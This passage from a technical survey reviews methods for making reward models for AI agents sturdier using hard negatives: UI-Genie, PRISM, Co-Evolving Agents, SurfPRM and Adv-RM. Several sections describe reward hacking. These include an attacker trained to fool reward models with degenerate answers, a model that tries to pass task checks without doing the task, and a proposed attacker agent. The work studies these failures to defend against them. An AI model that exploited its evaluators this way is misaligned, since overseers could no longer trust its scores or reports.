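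On each task the system runs a beam search. The agent proposes ten candidate actions at each step, the reward model scores them, and the search keeps the five paths with the highest total scores so far. Xiao and colleagues chose beam search over Monte Carlo tree search, a common choice in mathematics, because tree search takes a lot of compute and many taps on a phone leave the screen unchanged.

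When a trajectory ends, UI-Genie-RM classifies it as a success or a failure. If it is classified as a success, the agent trains on it and every step becomes a positive example for the reward model. If it is classified as a failure, the system runs five continuations from each intermediate step and labels the step positive if any of them succeeds, though this method has reliability problems. The three rounds added 59,000 examples to the original 458,000, divided almost equally between positives and negatives. They also gave the agent 2,208 new trajectories.

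The beam search resembles an attack on the reward model in that it favours paths the model scores highly, so a path that survives the search but then fails will often contain steps the model overrated. But the search is meant to find successes, so, like refreshing, it should produce fewer failures as the agent improves. Using harder tasks in each round partly offsets this.

Over three rounds, the reward model's score on judging single steps rose from 68.2 to 79.6. The agent's success rate on AndroidLab, a test of 138 phone tasks, rose from 18.1% to 38.7%, with most of the improvement in the first round.

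Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 56.6 with a prompt and no reward training. The 458,000 constructed examples therefore seem to have added about 12 points to the reward model's score, and the 59,000 examples from the agent's own search about 11. This fits what Cui and colleagues found in mathematics about the value of data from the current policy.

### What the ablations measured

Xiao and colleagues varied the amount of history and also trained separate models for steps and outcomes. Scores are F1 out of 100, and long tasks have more than ten steps.

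| Reward model | Steps | Outcomes | Steps, long tasks | Outcomes, long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 61.3 | 60.5 | 50.8 | 48.2 |
| One past screenshot | 72.4 | 73.8 | 64.7 | 66.1 |
| Three past screenshots | 77.8 | 79.5 | 71.5 | 72.3 |
| Five past screenshots | 79.6 | 82.1 | 68.7 | 70.5 |
| Five, with separate models | 75.2 | 73.4 | 70.3 | 62.1 |

History clearly matters, and so does treating "task complete" as an action, which raises outcome scores by nearly nine points. UI-Genie also says that deeper history helps most on hard tasks, but three screenshots did better than five on those tasks.

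None of these runs leaves out the mined negatives or the corrupted trajectories. UI-Genie is therefore evidence that the whole recipe works, but it doesn't show whether mining contributed anything. Xiao and colleagues break down their dataset by source collection, not by how the examples were produced, so even the number of mined examples is unclear.

The test data also favour the model because Xiao and colleagues built them much like the training data. The step-level negatives are agent errors that they checked by the same rules as in training. Of the 450 failed trajectories in the outcome test, they made 400 by corruption, as in training, and only 50 are real agent failures. A model could do well on this test by learning to recognise splices in the corrupted trajectories.

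The reward model gives weaker results when it is used to choose actions. With ten candidates per step, the share of AndroidControl tasks in which every action was right rose from 7.5% to 10.2% for a 3-billion-parameter agent, and from 14.7% to 16.2% for a 7-billion-parameter agent. On long tasks, the larger agent's step success rate fell from 61.1% to 58.9%.

### When the reward model judges its own outcomes

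The self-improvement loop has no independent check on outcomes. UI-Genie-RM labels which trajectories succeeded and then trains on its own labels. If it labels a failed trajectory as a success, every step of that trajectory enters its training data as a positive, and the agent learns to imitate those steps too. The continuation rollouts have the same weakness, because the same model presumably labels their outcomes.

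This is particularly bad for hard negatives. If a failed "terminate" is scored 0.95, the correct label of 0 would produce a gradient of 0.95 and lower the score sharply, but the model's own label of 1 produces a gradient of −0.05 and raises the score slightly. The loop can still correct an overrated early step if the model correctly classifies the outcome as a failure at the end, but it can't correct an error in that final classification.

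How often this happens depends on the agent as well as the judge. Let p be the share of trajectories that really succeed, f the share of failures that the judge accepts, and m the share of successes that it misses. Among accepted trajectories, the share that really succeeded is

p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

UI-Genie-RM's F1 on outcomes is 82.1, which would correspond to f and m of about 0.18 if it made both errors equally often. The agent's success rate on AndroidLab before the first round was also about 18%. With p, f and m all at 0.18, both terms in the denominator equal 0.148, so half of the accepted trajectories are failures. The real share was probably lower, because the search tries many paths and the first tasks came from the training data. But a judge that scores well on a balanced test can still accept many failures when most runs fail.

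In their limitations section, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that poor reward signals can let failed trajectories into the expanded data, but reply that the agent still improves substantially. That is a fair reply about the agent, because AndroidLab judges success by its own rules, without the reward model. But the agent's improvement is little evidence of whether the reward model's own blind spots shrank or grew.

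Li and colleagues took two precautions against accepting bad actions. During reinforcement learning, they penalized their reward model by 0.5 for accepting a wrong action but only 0.2 for rejecting a right one. They also let GPT-4o, as a second judge, overrule the reward model, and retrained the reward model on the overruled cases. In one example, the reward model approved a tap on "Confirm Seat Selection", and GPT-4o flagged that the film was on the wrong date.

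Over two rounds, the reward model's step success rose from 73.6% to 78.3%. But GPT-4o was right about the agent's own errors half as often as the model it was correcting, and combining the two raised accuracy only from 66.7% to 68.0%. A second judge helps to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses, and a general-purpose model may miss many of the same errors.

Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by taking every label from recorded actions. In their second round, the agent proposed actions, the first reward model helped choose among them, and the wrong choices became new negatives. This is close to a full round of hard-negative mining with independent labels. The round added about 82,000 balanced examples to 270,000, but the reward model's accuracy rose only from 83.19% to 83.56%.

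The new model was somewhat more useful than that suggests. On GUI-Odyssey, a second phone benchmark, it raised the step success of all five agents Wang and colleagues tested by a further 1.0 to 2.4 points. On AndroidControl, the change ranged from a loss of 1.0 points to a gain of 1.8. The accuracy test may have understated the benefit, because they collected it the same way as their training data and ordinary errors may dominate it. They did not train a model on 82,000 additional ordinary examples, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from selecting hard ones.

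### Small edits to good trajectories

Corrupted trajectories are often easy to spot because splicing makes the task visibly incoherent. *Aligning Agents via Planning* describes a subtler method, used to make some of the negatives in Plan-RewardBench, its benchmark for agents that call software tools and report back to a user. A language model rewrites the agent's visible text in a trajectory that a panel of judges scored highly, but leaves the tool calls and their results unchanged. Each edit introduces one fault, such as following a budget that the user has since changed, and keeps the style and length similar. The developers discard edits that change the user's request or accidentally contradict the tool results.

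These edits take little work because nobody has to run the tools again, but they can only produce failures of communication. If someone rewrote the text of a successful shopping trajectory but kept all the clicks, the agent would still have bought the right shoe, and WebShop's program would still return 1. Checking the state of the environment can't confirm such a negative, so its label depends on someone's judgement of the text.

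Plan-RewardBench handles this with three judges per trajectory, a further review when they disagree, and a final comparison of each pair. People also checked 291 of the 1,171 pairs. Agreement between two human annotators, corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa), ranged from 0.71 for complex planning to 0.86 for refusing unsafe requests.

Plan-RewardBench tests whether a reward model or judge prefers the better of two trajectories. Guessing would score 50%, and the best model, Qwen-Plus, averaged 69.96%. On the harder planning tasks with several user turns, GPT-5 scored only 45.8%. In a separate test of tool use, judges chose among four attempts by the same agent. Using Qwen-Plus as the judge raised the agent's score from 48.7 to 55.1, while a judge that had scored near chance on the benchmark barely helped.

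The benchmark measures something useful, but edited negatives are only part of its data. About 70% of its trajectories are ordinary agent runs, 22% come from edits by a language model and 8% from fixed rules. The results are not broken down by source, and no experiment trains a reward model on the edits. The edited negatives may well be harder than UI-Genie's splices, but nobody seems to have compared the two.

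### Later steps as negatives

In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) created negatives without editing any steps. Their method, PRISM, takes a later step from a mathematics solution and uses it as a negative for an earlier position. In solving a quadratic equation, for instance, writing the final root before the simplification that leads to it counts as a wrong next step, even if the root is correct. The negative is relevant to the problem, reads naturally and needs no new label.

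Agrawal and colleagues considered three alternatives. Steps from other problems are too easy to reject. Artificial edits can leave superficial traces that the reward model learns to detect instead of the error. Negatives from an adversarial model need extra generation and filtering, and sometimes human checking. These reasons are sensible, but the experiments don't test any of the alternatives, so the case against model-generated negatives is based on the extra work they require.

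Reward models accept too many wrong steps. In PRM800K, a large set of human-labelled solutions, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of full solutions are. Models trained on such data tend to approve steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps on PRMBench, a test of step-level judgement.

PRISM trains this model on pairs of possible next steps after the same beginning, with the loss

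L = −ln σ(r_right − r_wrong)

Here σ is the squashing function from the logit formula and r is the score of each step. Only the difference between the scores matters. Human labels gave 26,000 pairs, and later stages brought the total to about 220,000, of which the final model used 132,000. Training started with pairs the model already separated well and moved on to harder ones.

| Training | Wrong steps accepted | Right steps rejected | PRMBench score |
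|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.3% | 4.3% | 65.5 |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs, easy to hard | 60.6% | 7.2% | 67.3 |
| Ordinary loss, with later-step negatives | 67.0% | 6.0% | 65.6 |
| PRISM, with later-step negatives | 47.1% | 12.7% | 68.0 |

With the ordinary loss, the later-step negatives hardly helped. When they were used with the pairwise loss, the share of wrong steps the model accepted fell by another 13 points, although that run also had eleven times as much data. However, the model rejected right steps three times as often as it had originally.

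Agrawal and colleagues regard this as a good trade. They prove that when a developer picks the best of many answers, false positives limit the final accuracy, while false negatives only increase the number of samples needed. Their limit is the earlier formula with m set to 0. But their claim about false negatives assumes that there are no false positives. When f is above zero, a larger m also lowers the limit. With the rates in the table and a policy that is right half the time, the limit rises from 58% to 65%. Ignoring false negatives would give a rise from 59% to 68%, so the trade is still worthwhile here, but less so than the proof suggests.

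Other results were mixed. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution, F1 rose from 81.8 to 82.4 on grade-school problems but fell from 66.7 to 64.8 on one of the olympiad sets. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained on PRISM's scores reached 42.5% on grade-school problems, compared with 31.2% for one trained on the original reward model's scores, but did slightly worse on olympiad problems.

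PRISM also discards every pair in which the reward model scores the wrong step above the right one, because Agrawal and colleagues consider these pairs too difficult to learn from reliably. They contain the model's worst mistakes, which hard-negative training would prioritize. Some are probably mislabelled, since a later step can be a good shortcut, so discarding the pairs also removes some wrong labels.

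Shortcuts would be a bigger problem for agents. A shopper can choose the size and colour in either order, so many later actions are already valid. Others are impossible because the button isn't on the screen yet, and a reward model learns little from rejecting them. The useful negatives are actions that are possible but premature. For example, "Buy" is often available before the agent has chosen any options, and WebShop's agent made the mistake of clicking it too early when buying the pillow cover.

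## Training an agent to fail narrowly: Co-Evolving Agents

A developer can also train an agent to produce failures like the premature "Buy". The agent really takes every action in these trajectories, so they contain no splices for a reward model to detect, and the environment's program can confirm that the agent failed. Jung, Padhi and colleagues (2025) trained such a failure agent in *Co-Evolving Agents* and used its trajectories as negatives for a target agent, which learns to do the tasks properly. Their system has no step reward model, but it is the clearest example of generating whole agent trajectories as negatives.

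Jung and colleagues started from ETO, a method from *Trial and Error* (2024). An ETO agent attempts each training task, and training then makes an expert's trajectory for that task more likely and the agent's failed one less likely. They argue that these raw failures are often too crude for the agent to learn much from. If the agent bought the first product it saw, for example, almost any feature of the expert's trajectory distinguishes it from the failure, and the agent may memorise the few expert trajectories it has.

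### Two agents from one starting policy

Both agents start as copies of a policy trained to imitate experts. They attempt the training tasks, with one rollout per instruction, and the environment gives each trajectory a reward from 0 to 1. Any trajectory with a reward below 1 counts as a failure. The failure agent trains only on pairs of failures at the same task, one from each agent, and learns to prefer the failure with the higher reward.

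It learns by DPO, which AgentPRM applied to single responses. In this system the loss covers whole trajectories:

L = −ln σ(β ln [π(e⁺) / π_ref(e⁺)] − β ln [π(e⁻) / π_ref(e⁻)])

The preferred trajectory is e⁺ and the other is e⁻. π(e) is the probability that the failure agent takes all the actions in trajectory e, π_ref is a fixed reference policy, and σ is again the squashing function. Jung and colleagues set β, which scales the changes in log probability, between 0.1 and 0.5.

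One WebShop task was to buy a machine-washable curtain, 52 by 90 inches, for under 60 dollars. An ETO agent clicked an early search result, chose the size and bought the curtain in four steps without checking anything else, earning a reward of 0.50. The failure agent looked through several products, checked washability, size and price, and bought one in eight steps, earning 0.75.

Suppose these two trajectories form a training pair, and the failure agent starts out identical to the reference policy. Both ratios are then 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the careful trajectory and halves that of the careless one, then with β at 0.5, the value inside σ becomes 0.5 × (ln 2 + ln 2) = 0.69. Applying σ gives two thirds, and the loss falls to 0.41. The rewards affect the loss only by deciding which trajectory is e⁺, so a pair with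 rewards of 0.75 and 0 would have given the same numbers.

The target agent trains on more kinds of pairs. It learns to prefer the expert's trajectory to either agent's failures, and to prefer the better of two failures when one comes from each agent. Training can therefore make the careful curtain purchase less likely when it is paired with the expert's trajectory and more likely when it is paired with a careless purchase. An extra term with a tenth of the weight trains the target agent to imitate preferred trajectories directly. Jung and colleagues switch this term off for pairs of failures so that the agent doesn't copy mistakes.

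The formula also suggests why near misses would be useful. A trajectory's log probability is a sum over its actions, so if the expert and the failed agent begin with the same actions, those terms cancel and training acts only on what happens after they diverge. If they match until the final choice of colour, the agent learns about that choice. This depends on the expert being right, but for WebShop, Jung and colleagues kept expert trajectories with any reward above 0.7, so some of the "expert" purchases may be near misses themselves.

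### Gains over raw failures

Jung and colleagues trained three open models, Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 13B and Qwen3 4B. Besides WebShop, they used ScienceWorld, a text game of elementary science experiments, and InterCodeSQL, where an agent answers questions by querying a database. The two agents went through three iterations on WebShop and ScienceWorld and five on InterCodeSQL. The table gives average reward out of 100 for the two smaller models. The unseen ScienceWorld tasks are new variations of the training tasks, such as boiling lead instead of water.

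| Model and training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | InterCodeSQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, imitation only | 59.2 | 47.3 | 41.9 | 30.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, ETO | 63.0 | 65.6 | 55.5 | 49.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, with failure agent | 66.7 | 69.7 | 62.0 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation only | 63.9 | 43.6 | 40.8 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, ETO | 65.7 | 58.6 | 55.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, with failure agent | 72.5 | 65.1 | 58.5 | 69.1 |

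The failure agent beat ETO in all eight comparisons, by 3.3 to 10.3 points. Averaged over the four tests, the gain is 4.7 points for Llama-2-7B and 6.7 for Qwen3. (The paper gives Llama-2-7B's average as 64.1, which would make its gain 5.8, but the four scores average 63.1.) Each test has only about 200 tasks, so a single difference of three or four points is uncertain, but eight differences in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance.

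Part of the gain in average reward could come from failing less badly rather than completing more tasks, because the target agent learns directly to prefer a failure that scores 0.75 to one that scores 0.50.

Jung and colleagues also checked whether any second agent would have helped. When they replaced the failure agent with one trained in the ordinary ETO way, the WebShop reward was 62.8, about the same as for ETO alone. Another method, which imitates the agent's own successful rollouts, improved only from 60.9 to 61.9 on WebShop when it sampled difficult tasks more often. But that method scored 71.6 on the seen ScienceWorld tasks with Llama-2-7B, above the failure agent's 69.7.

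These controls make it likely that training on failures mattered, but the failures may not have had to be near misses. The failure agent also adds pairs in which both attempts are failures, which ETO doesn't use. Ranking ordinary failures against each other, without a failure agent, would separate the two explanations.

A ScienceWorld example in which the task was to grow a lemon suggests that these pairs matter a good deal. The ETO agent planted seeds in pots that contained only water, then waited, and received a reward of 0.25. The failure agent dug up soil, filled the pots, planted the seeds and got a lemon, but worded its last command wrongly and received 0.50. The target agent later followed much the same procedure and succeeded. Jung and colleagues say that it learned these skills from the failure. If so, the near miss served partly as a good example, which can happen when it is paired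 with a worse trajectory.

### How close the failures come

Jung and colleagues call any failure with a reward above 0.6 a hard negative, which this report calls a near-miss failure. They chose a fairly low threshold because trajectories with rewards above 0.7 to 0.8 make up less than 1% of what agents like these produce. The curtain purchase, at 0.75, is therefore an unusually high-scoring example.

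With the failure agent, near misses made up a larger share of all trajectories on every benchmark. But failures of every kind became more common, so it also helps to calculate what share of the failures were near misses.

| Benchmark | Near misses, % of all trajectories: ETO | With failure agent | Near misses, % of failures: ETO | With failure agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 22.7 | 25.0 | 47 | 41 |
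| ScienceWorld | 5.4 | 14.1 | 22 | 28 |
| InterCodeSQL | 3.2 | 7.5 | 8 | 14 |

The failures moved closer to success on ScienceWorld and InterCodeSQL but slightly further away on WebShop. If ETO's agent had failed as often as the agents in the new system, with its usual mix of failures, 28% of its trajectories would have been near misses instead of 25%. The WebShop reward still improved by 3.7 and 6.8 points, so something other than nearness to success must have contributed.

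One candidate is the variety of the failure agent's trajectories. Jung and colleagues used a language model to turn each trajectory into a vector, then measured the distances between trajectories for the same instruction. The failure agent's trajectories were further apart on average than ETO's, and the distances varied more. This is encouraging, but the vectors capture differences in text, and trajectories with different text can fail for the same reason.

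Some trajectories labelled as failures may be correct. For one database question, about reviewers who gave a film more than three stars, Jung and colleagues say that the agent reached the correct answer, although the environment gave it a reward of 0.75 and labelled it a failure. One such pair does limited harm in DPO, but a reward model that learned to score this trajectory at zero would learn to reject correct work.

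### Turning the failure agent into an attacker

The failure agent learns to earn more partial credit from the environment's program and never receives a learned score. A failure that earns more partial credit doesn't necessarily fool a reward model.

To make the failure agent an attacker, a developer would first have to change how it ranks failures. The outcome check would still determine which trajectories failed, but the reward model's score would determine which of two failures is e⁺. Suppose the reward model gives the careless curtain purchase 0.9 and the careful one 0.6. Jung and colleagues' failure agent learns to prefer the careful purchase, but an attacker should learn to prefer the careless one, because the reward model's score for it is more wrong. The generator in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) is already trained toward this kind of goal, but it corrupts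 single reasoning steps.

Ranking by the learned score would also make the method usable on more tasks. Jung and colleagues need tasks that give partial credit, because two failures with the same reward can't form a pair. Many web benchmarks don't give partial credit. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) shows a failed run that scored 0 on WebArena-Verified, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites. A step reward model gives different scores even to failures that the benchmark scores 0.

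Each step of these failures would then need a label before they could be added to the reward model's training data. Labelling all eight steps of the careful curtain purchase as bad would teach the model to give low scores to checking whether a curtain is washable. The labels could come from continuation rollouts, which take extra compute, or from a model trained to locate mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) trains such a model for software and computer-use agents. On a failed trajectory, most of the model's reward is the product of how well it leaves correct steps alone and how well it catches wrong ones, so the product is zero if it calls every step correct or every step wrong.

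The pairs would also need new scores in every round. Partial credit for a given purchase doesn't change between iterations, so Jung and colleagues' failure agent always has the same goal. An attacker's goal changes each time the reward model is retrained, and the ranking in an old pair may then be wrong. Jung and colleagues describe an implicit arms race between their two agents, but only the data change between iterations, and three to five iterations would in any case be weak evidence of whether such a contest ends.

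Keeping the failures realistic is harder. An agent trained only to raise a learned score could drift into behaviour that no ordinary policy would show. Jung and colleagues' failure agent stayed competent, which they credit to training data that included the target agent's failures, since these often contain real progress. An attacker would probably need to train on such failures too.

A simpler experiment, with no attacker, could test whether near-miss failures improve a scorer as well as a policy. Jung and colleagues used the trained target agent only to act, but it can also serve as a step reward model. The quantity β ln [π / π_ref] in the DPO loss has the same form as PRIME's reward score, and it also splits into one term per action. A developer could check whether the target agent's action scores catch more mistakes than those of an ETO agent.

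### Generated wrong actions for web agents: SurfPRM

No study published by early December 2026 seems to have trained a step reward model on whole trajectories from an agent that had learned to fail. The closest work generates single wrong actions instead. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the web-agent reward model SurfPRM this way in *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* and compared it with models trained on ordinary sampled negatives.

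SurfPRM receives the instruction, the page, the action history and two candidate actions. It writes a short justification and picks the better action instead of scoring each one. Earlier training data, from a system called WebArbiter, paired an expert's action with an alternative sampled from various policies. Peng and colleagues found that both actions had the same type and referred to something on the page in only 24% of those pairs. In the others, a reward model could often pick the right answer by detecting that one action clicked a button that didn't exist.

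To make harder pairs, Peng and colleagues took 854 successful trajectories from 50 websites and built a graph of each site, which records which elements contain others and which ones users clicked in sequence. Six rules then use the graph to propose a wrong action for each correct one:

- choose a nearby element, such as 25 February instead of 28 January in a booking calendar;
- choose an element with similar text elsewhere in the graph, such as the 1984 film of *Dune* instead of the 2021 one;
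- repeat an earlier action;
- take a later action too early, such as submitting a search before typing anything;
- move away from the goal;
- go back to an earlier state and create a loop.

The similar-text and away-from-goal rules supplied 92% of the final 9,821 pairs. Premature actions, the kind of mistake WebShop's agent made with the pillow cover, supplied only 304.

Peng and colleagues had a stronger model judge each pair five times and discarded a pair only if the model disagreed with the label every time. This removed 179 of 10,000 pairs. People who checked 100 of the pairs found that 12 of the "wrong" actions were valid alternatives, so the filter was too lenient. The sampled WebArbiter data had more of these errors, at 30 in 100.

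Peng and colleagues trained six open models on each dataset, using about 10,000 pairs from the same source demonstrations. When tested on choosing the better of two actions, all six had higher average accuracy with the generated negatives, by 1.8 to 6.5 points. The largest gain came mostly from AssistantBench, one of the three test environments and apparently a small one. They also used the reward models to choose among five proposed actions at each step on WebArena-Lite, a set of web tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

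| How the agent chose its actions | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 23.5 | 31.9 |
| Reward model trained on sampled negatives | 32.9 | 38.2 |
| Reward model trained on generated negatives | 36.3 | 46.1 |

The improvement was uneven. On tasks in GitLab, a site for managing code, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 56% without a reward model to 41% with SurfPRM, perhaps because most of the training sites were consumer sites.

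This is the best direct evidence that generated negatives can beat ordinary ones for a web agent's step reward model. Part of the advantage may come from cleaner labels, though, since the sampled data had two and a half times as many bad labels. Peng and colleagues also generated negatives from the current page alone, without the graph, and kept the judge and the proportion of closely matched pairs about the same. For the smallest model, accuracy was 75.5%, compared with 80.7% with the graph and 74.2% with sampled negatives. Evidently, making the wrong action look like the right one was not enough, and knowing how people move through the site also helped.

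SurfPRM still lacks most of what an attacker needs. Its rules produce the same actions regardless of the reward model's current errors, nobody executes the actions to check their results, and the process runs only once. Equal numbers of pairs also don't mean equal compute, because every generated pair needed five judgements from the stronger model.

Most other recent reward models for agents take their negatives from ordinary policies. *Beyond Binary* (2026) had a policy propose 64 actions at each recorded phone screen and used about 25 that differed from the recorded action as negatives. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) collects failed runs of tool-using agents and has a language model mark the step that went wrong. *ARCO* (2026) updates its step evaluator and its policy on the same rollouts, so the evaluator's training data is refreshed often. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*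 (2026) keeps a successful trajectory but changes the task. A language model writes an instruction that is plausible for the same screens but not fulfilled by the trajectory, then marks the step where the mismatch becomes clear. Producing a failure with a step label this way takes little effort, but its value depends on how subtle the mismatch is, since prompted GPT-4o easily recognised swapped instructions in Li and colleagues' tests on phones.

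Repeated attack and repair has been used for agents, but to repair coded outcome checks. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, alternate between a model that tries to pass a task's checks without doing the task and a model that fixes the checks. Known legitimate solutions must still pass after every fix. Alternating left stronger models fewer ways to exploit the checks than gathering many attacks first and making one repair. This favours working in rounds, but the benefit may not carry over fully to a step reward model, because a programmer can change one check without changing the others, whereas retraining a neural network on new negatives can shift its scores for actions it used to judge correctly.

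## Searching with reinforcement learning: Adv-RM

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes Adv-RM, which uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker to write bad answers that a reward model scores highly. Adv-RM adds these answers to the reward model's training data as negatives, retrains the model and attacks it again. This is the clearest example of the full loop of attack and repair, but it comes from chat, where the reward model gives one score to a whole answer and no outcome check can establish that an answer is bad.

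Adv-RM uses a second reward model instead of an outcome check, and searches for answers on which the two reward models disagree. Disagreement within an ensemble failed to reveal over-optimisation in Choudhury's text game because all the scores rose together. Adv-RM differs because its attacker deliberately searches for disagreement.

### The attacker's reward

Call the reward model under attack the target and the other one the comparison model. The simplest objective would be to make their scores as different as possible. Bukharin and colleagues rejected it because two models can agree that an answer is good and still disagree about how good. They gave the attacker this reward for answering prompt x with y:

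R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) > T(x)

R₁(x, y) − C, otherwise

R₁ is the target's score and R₂ is the comparison model's, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold T(x) is the target's average score for answers to the same prompt from the chat model before any reinforcement learning. The weight λ was between 8 and 12, and C is a penalty of about 25 for missing the threshold.

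Three invented answers illustrate this, with λ = 10 and a threshold of 0. In every row, the target's score is 2 points higher than the comparison model's.

| Answer | Target | Comparison model | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models like it | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3 − 10 = −7 |
| Only the target likes it | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Both models dislike it | −1.0 | −3.0 | −1 − 25 = −26 |

The large weight on the comparison model pushes the attacker toward answers that one model scores high and the other scores low, but it also makes the threshold essential. Without the threshold, the answer that both models score low would earn −1 + 30 = 29, the highest reward of the three, and the attacker would learn to write text that fools neither model.

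### Negatives without human labels

The attacker produced many answers during training, and Bukharin and colleagues kept only those that passed two tests. The target's score had to exceed the threshold, and the weighted difference R₁ − λR₂ had to be more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary answers. If the differences followed a bell curve, only about one ordinary answer in 40 would pass the second test.

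Each surviving answer becomes the rejected half of a training pair. The preferred half is an ordinary answer to the same prompt, chosen from those the target scores above average. Nobody compares the two answers to check the label, but few labels will be wrong if the attacker's answers are almost always worse than ordinary ones.

The target scores the rejected answer higher in every pair, so the rejected answer is a hard negative if it is actually worse. The reward model trains on these pairs with the same pairwise loss as PRISM, and the pairs it misranks most confidently produce the largest gradients. Bukharin and colleagues train a new reward model from scratch in each round, so the large gradients appear only if the new model starts to learn the old one's mistakes.

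### How often the attacks succeed

To measure success without human judges, Bukharin and colleagues built a synthetic test in which a large reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, defined the true quality of an answer. They used it to relabel a public preference dataset, then trained two smaller reward models on the result, one as the target and one as the comparison model. The two differed only in the order of their training data. An attack succeeded if the target scored the attacker's answer above an ordinary one and the large model scored it below. A stricter test required the large model to score the attacker's answer more than 1.96 standard deviations below the average ordinary answer.

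Adv-RM succeeded on 99.3% of the training prompts, and on 92.9% by the stricter test. Bukharin and colleagues also trained an ordinary policy against the target for 150 steps, three times the number that gave the best true quality. Its answers were successful attacks on only 8.3% of prompts, or 2.9% by the stricter test. A developer who refreshed on this policy's answers would find far fewer hard negatives than Adv-RM did. The comparison favours Adv-RM somewhat, because it made four attempts at each prompt and used the one with the largest disagreement.

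The 8% figure also depends on how far the ordinary policy's training had progressed. After 150 steps, its answers were often still good, with quirks such as excessive formatting. Tiwari and colleagues trained mathematics policies against frozen reward models on problems far too hard for the policies, which then produced almost nothing but hard negatives. An attacker has the greatest advantage early, before ordinary training has led to a serious exploit.

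Bukharin and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. By the stricter test, success fell from 92.9% to 73.3% without the filter and to 16.4% when both models had equal weight. Without the threshold it fell to zero, as expected from the invented example.

They then attacked three large public reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Four people judged 50 pairs for each method without knowing which method produced which answer. Two language models judged larger samples.

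| Target | Over-optimised policy, human judges | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 24% | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Being large did little to protect the reward models from an attacker with only 8 billion parameters. But the assumption that lets Adv-RM skip human labels is weaker here than in the synthetic test. If the attacks on the 340-billion-parameter model had been used to build training pairs, up to a fifth of the labels might have been wrong or doubtful. Replacing the human judges with a language model would not always have helped, because Llama 405B classified only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model as successful.

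Most of the highly scored answers were bad in ways a person would spot quickly. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter model to text without punctuation.

Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly to other models, and attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other. The method favours such a result, because the attack on the larger Nemotron model used the 70-billion-parameter one as its comparison model and rewarded the attacker for answers that model scored low. The results are therefore only limited evidence that each reward model has its own weaknesses.

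### What retraining changed

Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the attacker's pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model on the combined data, and then trained a policy against that model. In the synthetic setting, the policy's true quality peaked only slightly higher than with an ordinary reward model, but it fell much less afterwards. With real human preference data and language models as judges, the policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps.

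The benefit of the extra stability therefore depends on whether the developer can tell when to stop training. A developer with a reliable outcome check can measure success during training, keep the best version of the policy and lose little by using an ordinary reward model. The stability is worth more when success takes a lot of effort to measure, as on a live website.

Retraining did not make the reward model worse at ordinary comparisons. Its RewardBench score rose from 83.3 to 84.0, with a gain on difficult chat questions and a small loss on easy ones.

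Bukharin and colleagues also compared Adv-RM with averaging an ensemble, penalising disagreement in an ensemble, and RRM, an earlier method that adds random answers to other prompts as negatives. RRM performed strongly even though its negatives are easy to recognise, but training with Adv-RM was more stable. None of the comparisons refreshed the reward model on the policy's own answers, so the experiments show that using an attacker improves on a fixed reward model, which is a weaker baseline than a refreshed one. Adv-RM also needed about three times as much computing as ordinary training.

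A second round helped, and further rounds added little. After two rounds this attacker no longer succeeded, although a different attacker might have.

Using more than about 1,000 attack examples made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the examples are too similar, so a reward model trained on too many of them overfits. Suppose most attacks on a model lack punctuation. A few hundred pairs are enough to teach the model that missing punctuation is bad. But the pairwise loss never reaches zero, so training on thousands more keeps widening the gap between the scores of punctuated and unpunctuated answers. Punctuation could then count for too much when the model compares two reasonable answers.

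Another possible cause is that the preferred answer in every attack pair comes from the ordinary policy. With enough of these pairs, the reward model could learn to prefer anything resembling the policy's usual writing and then penalise the policy for improving. Bukharin and colleagues did not test either explanation. One test would be to compare several thousand similar attacks with the same number of varied ones.

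### Disagreement as a sign of poor quality

Adv-RM assumes that an answer is bad if the target likes it and the comparison model doesn't. Bukharin and colleagues checked this in the synthetic setting by correlating disagreement with true quality. The correlation was −0.05 for ordinary answers, so disagreement was almost no help in predicting quality. It was −0.70 for the attacker's answers, so disagreement accounted for about half of the variation in their quality.

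The likely reason is that two reward models differ slightly on most ordinary answers because of training noise that has little to do with quality, while the attacker finds much larger differences. This is why the filter keeps only unusually large differences, and why penalising every disagreement during policy training is less useful. It also fits an earlier finding by Gleave and Irving, which Afrin and Shihab (2026) cite in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, that using ensemble disagreement to choose which answers to label worked no better than choosing them at random.

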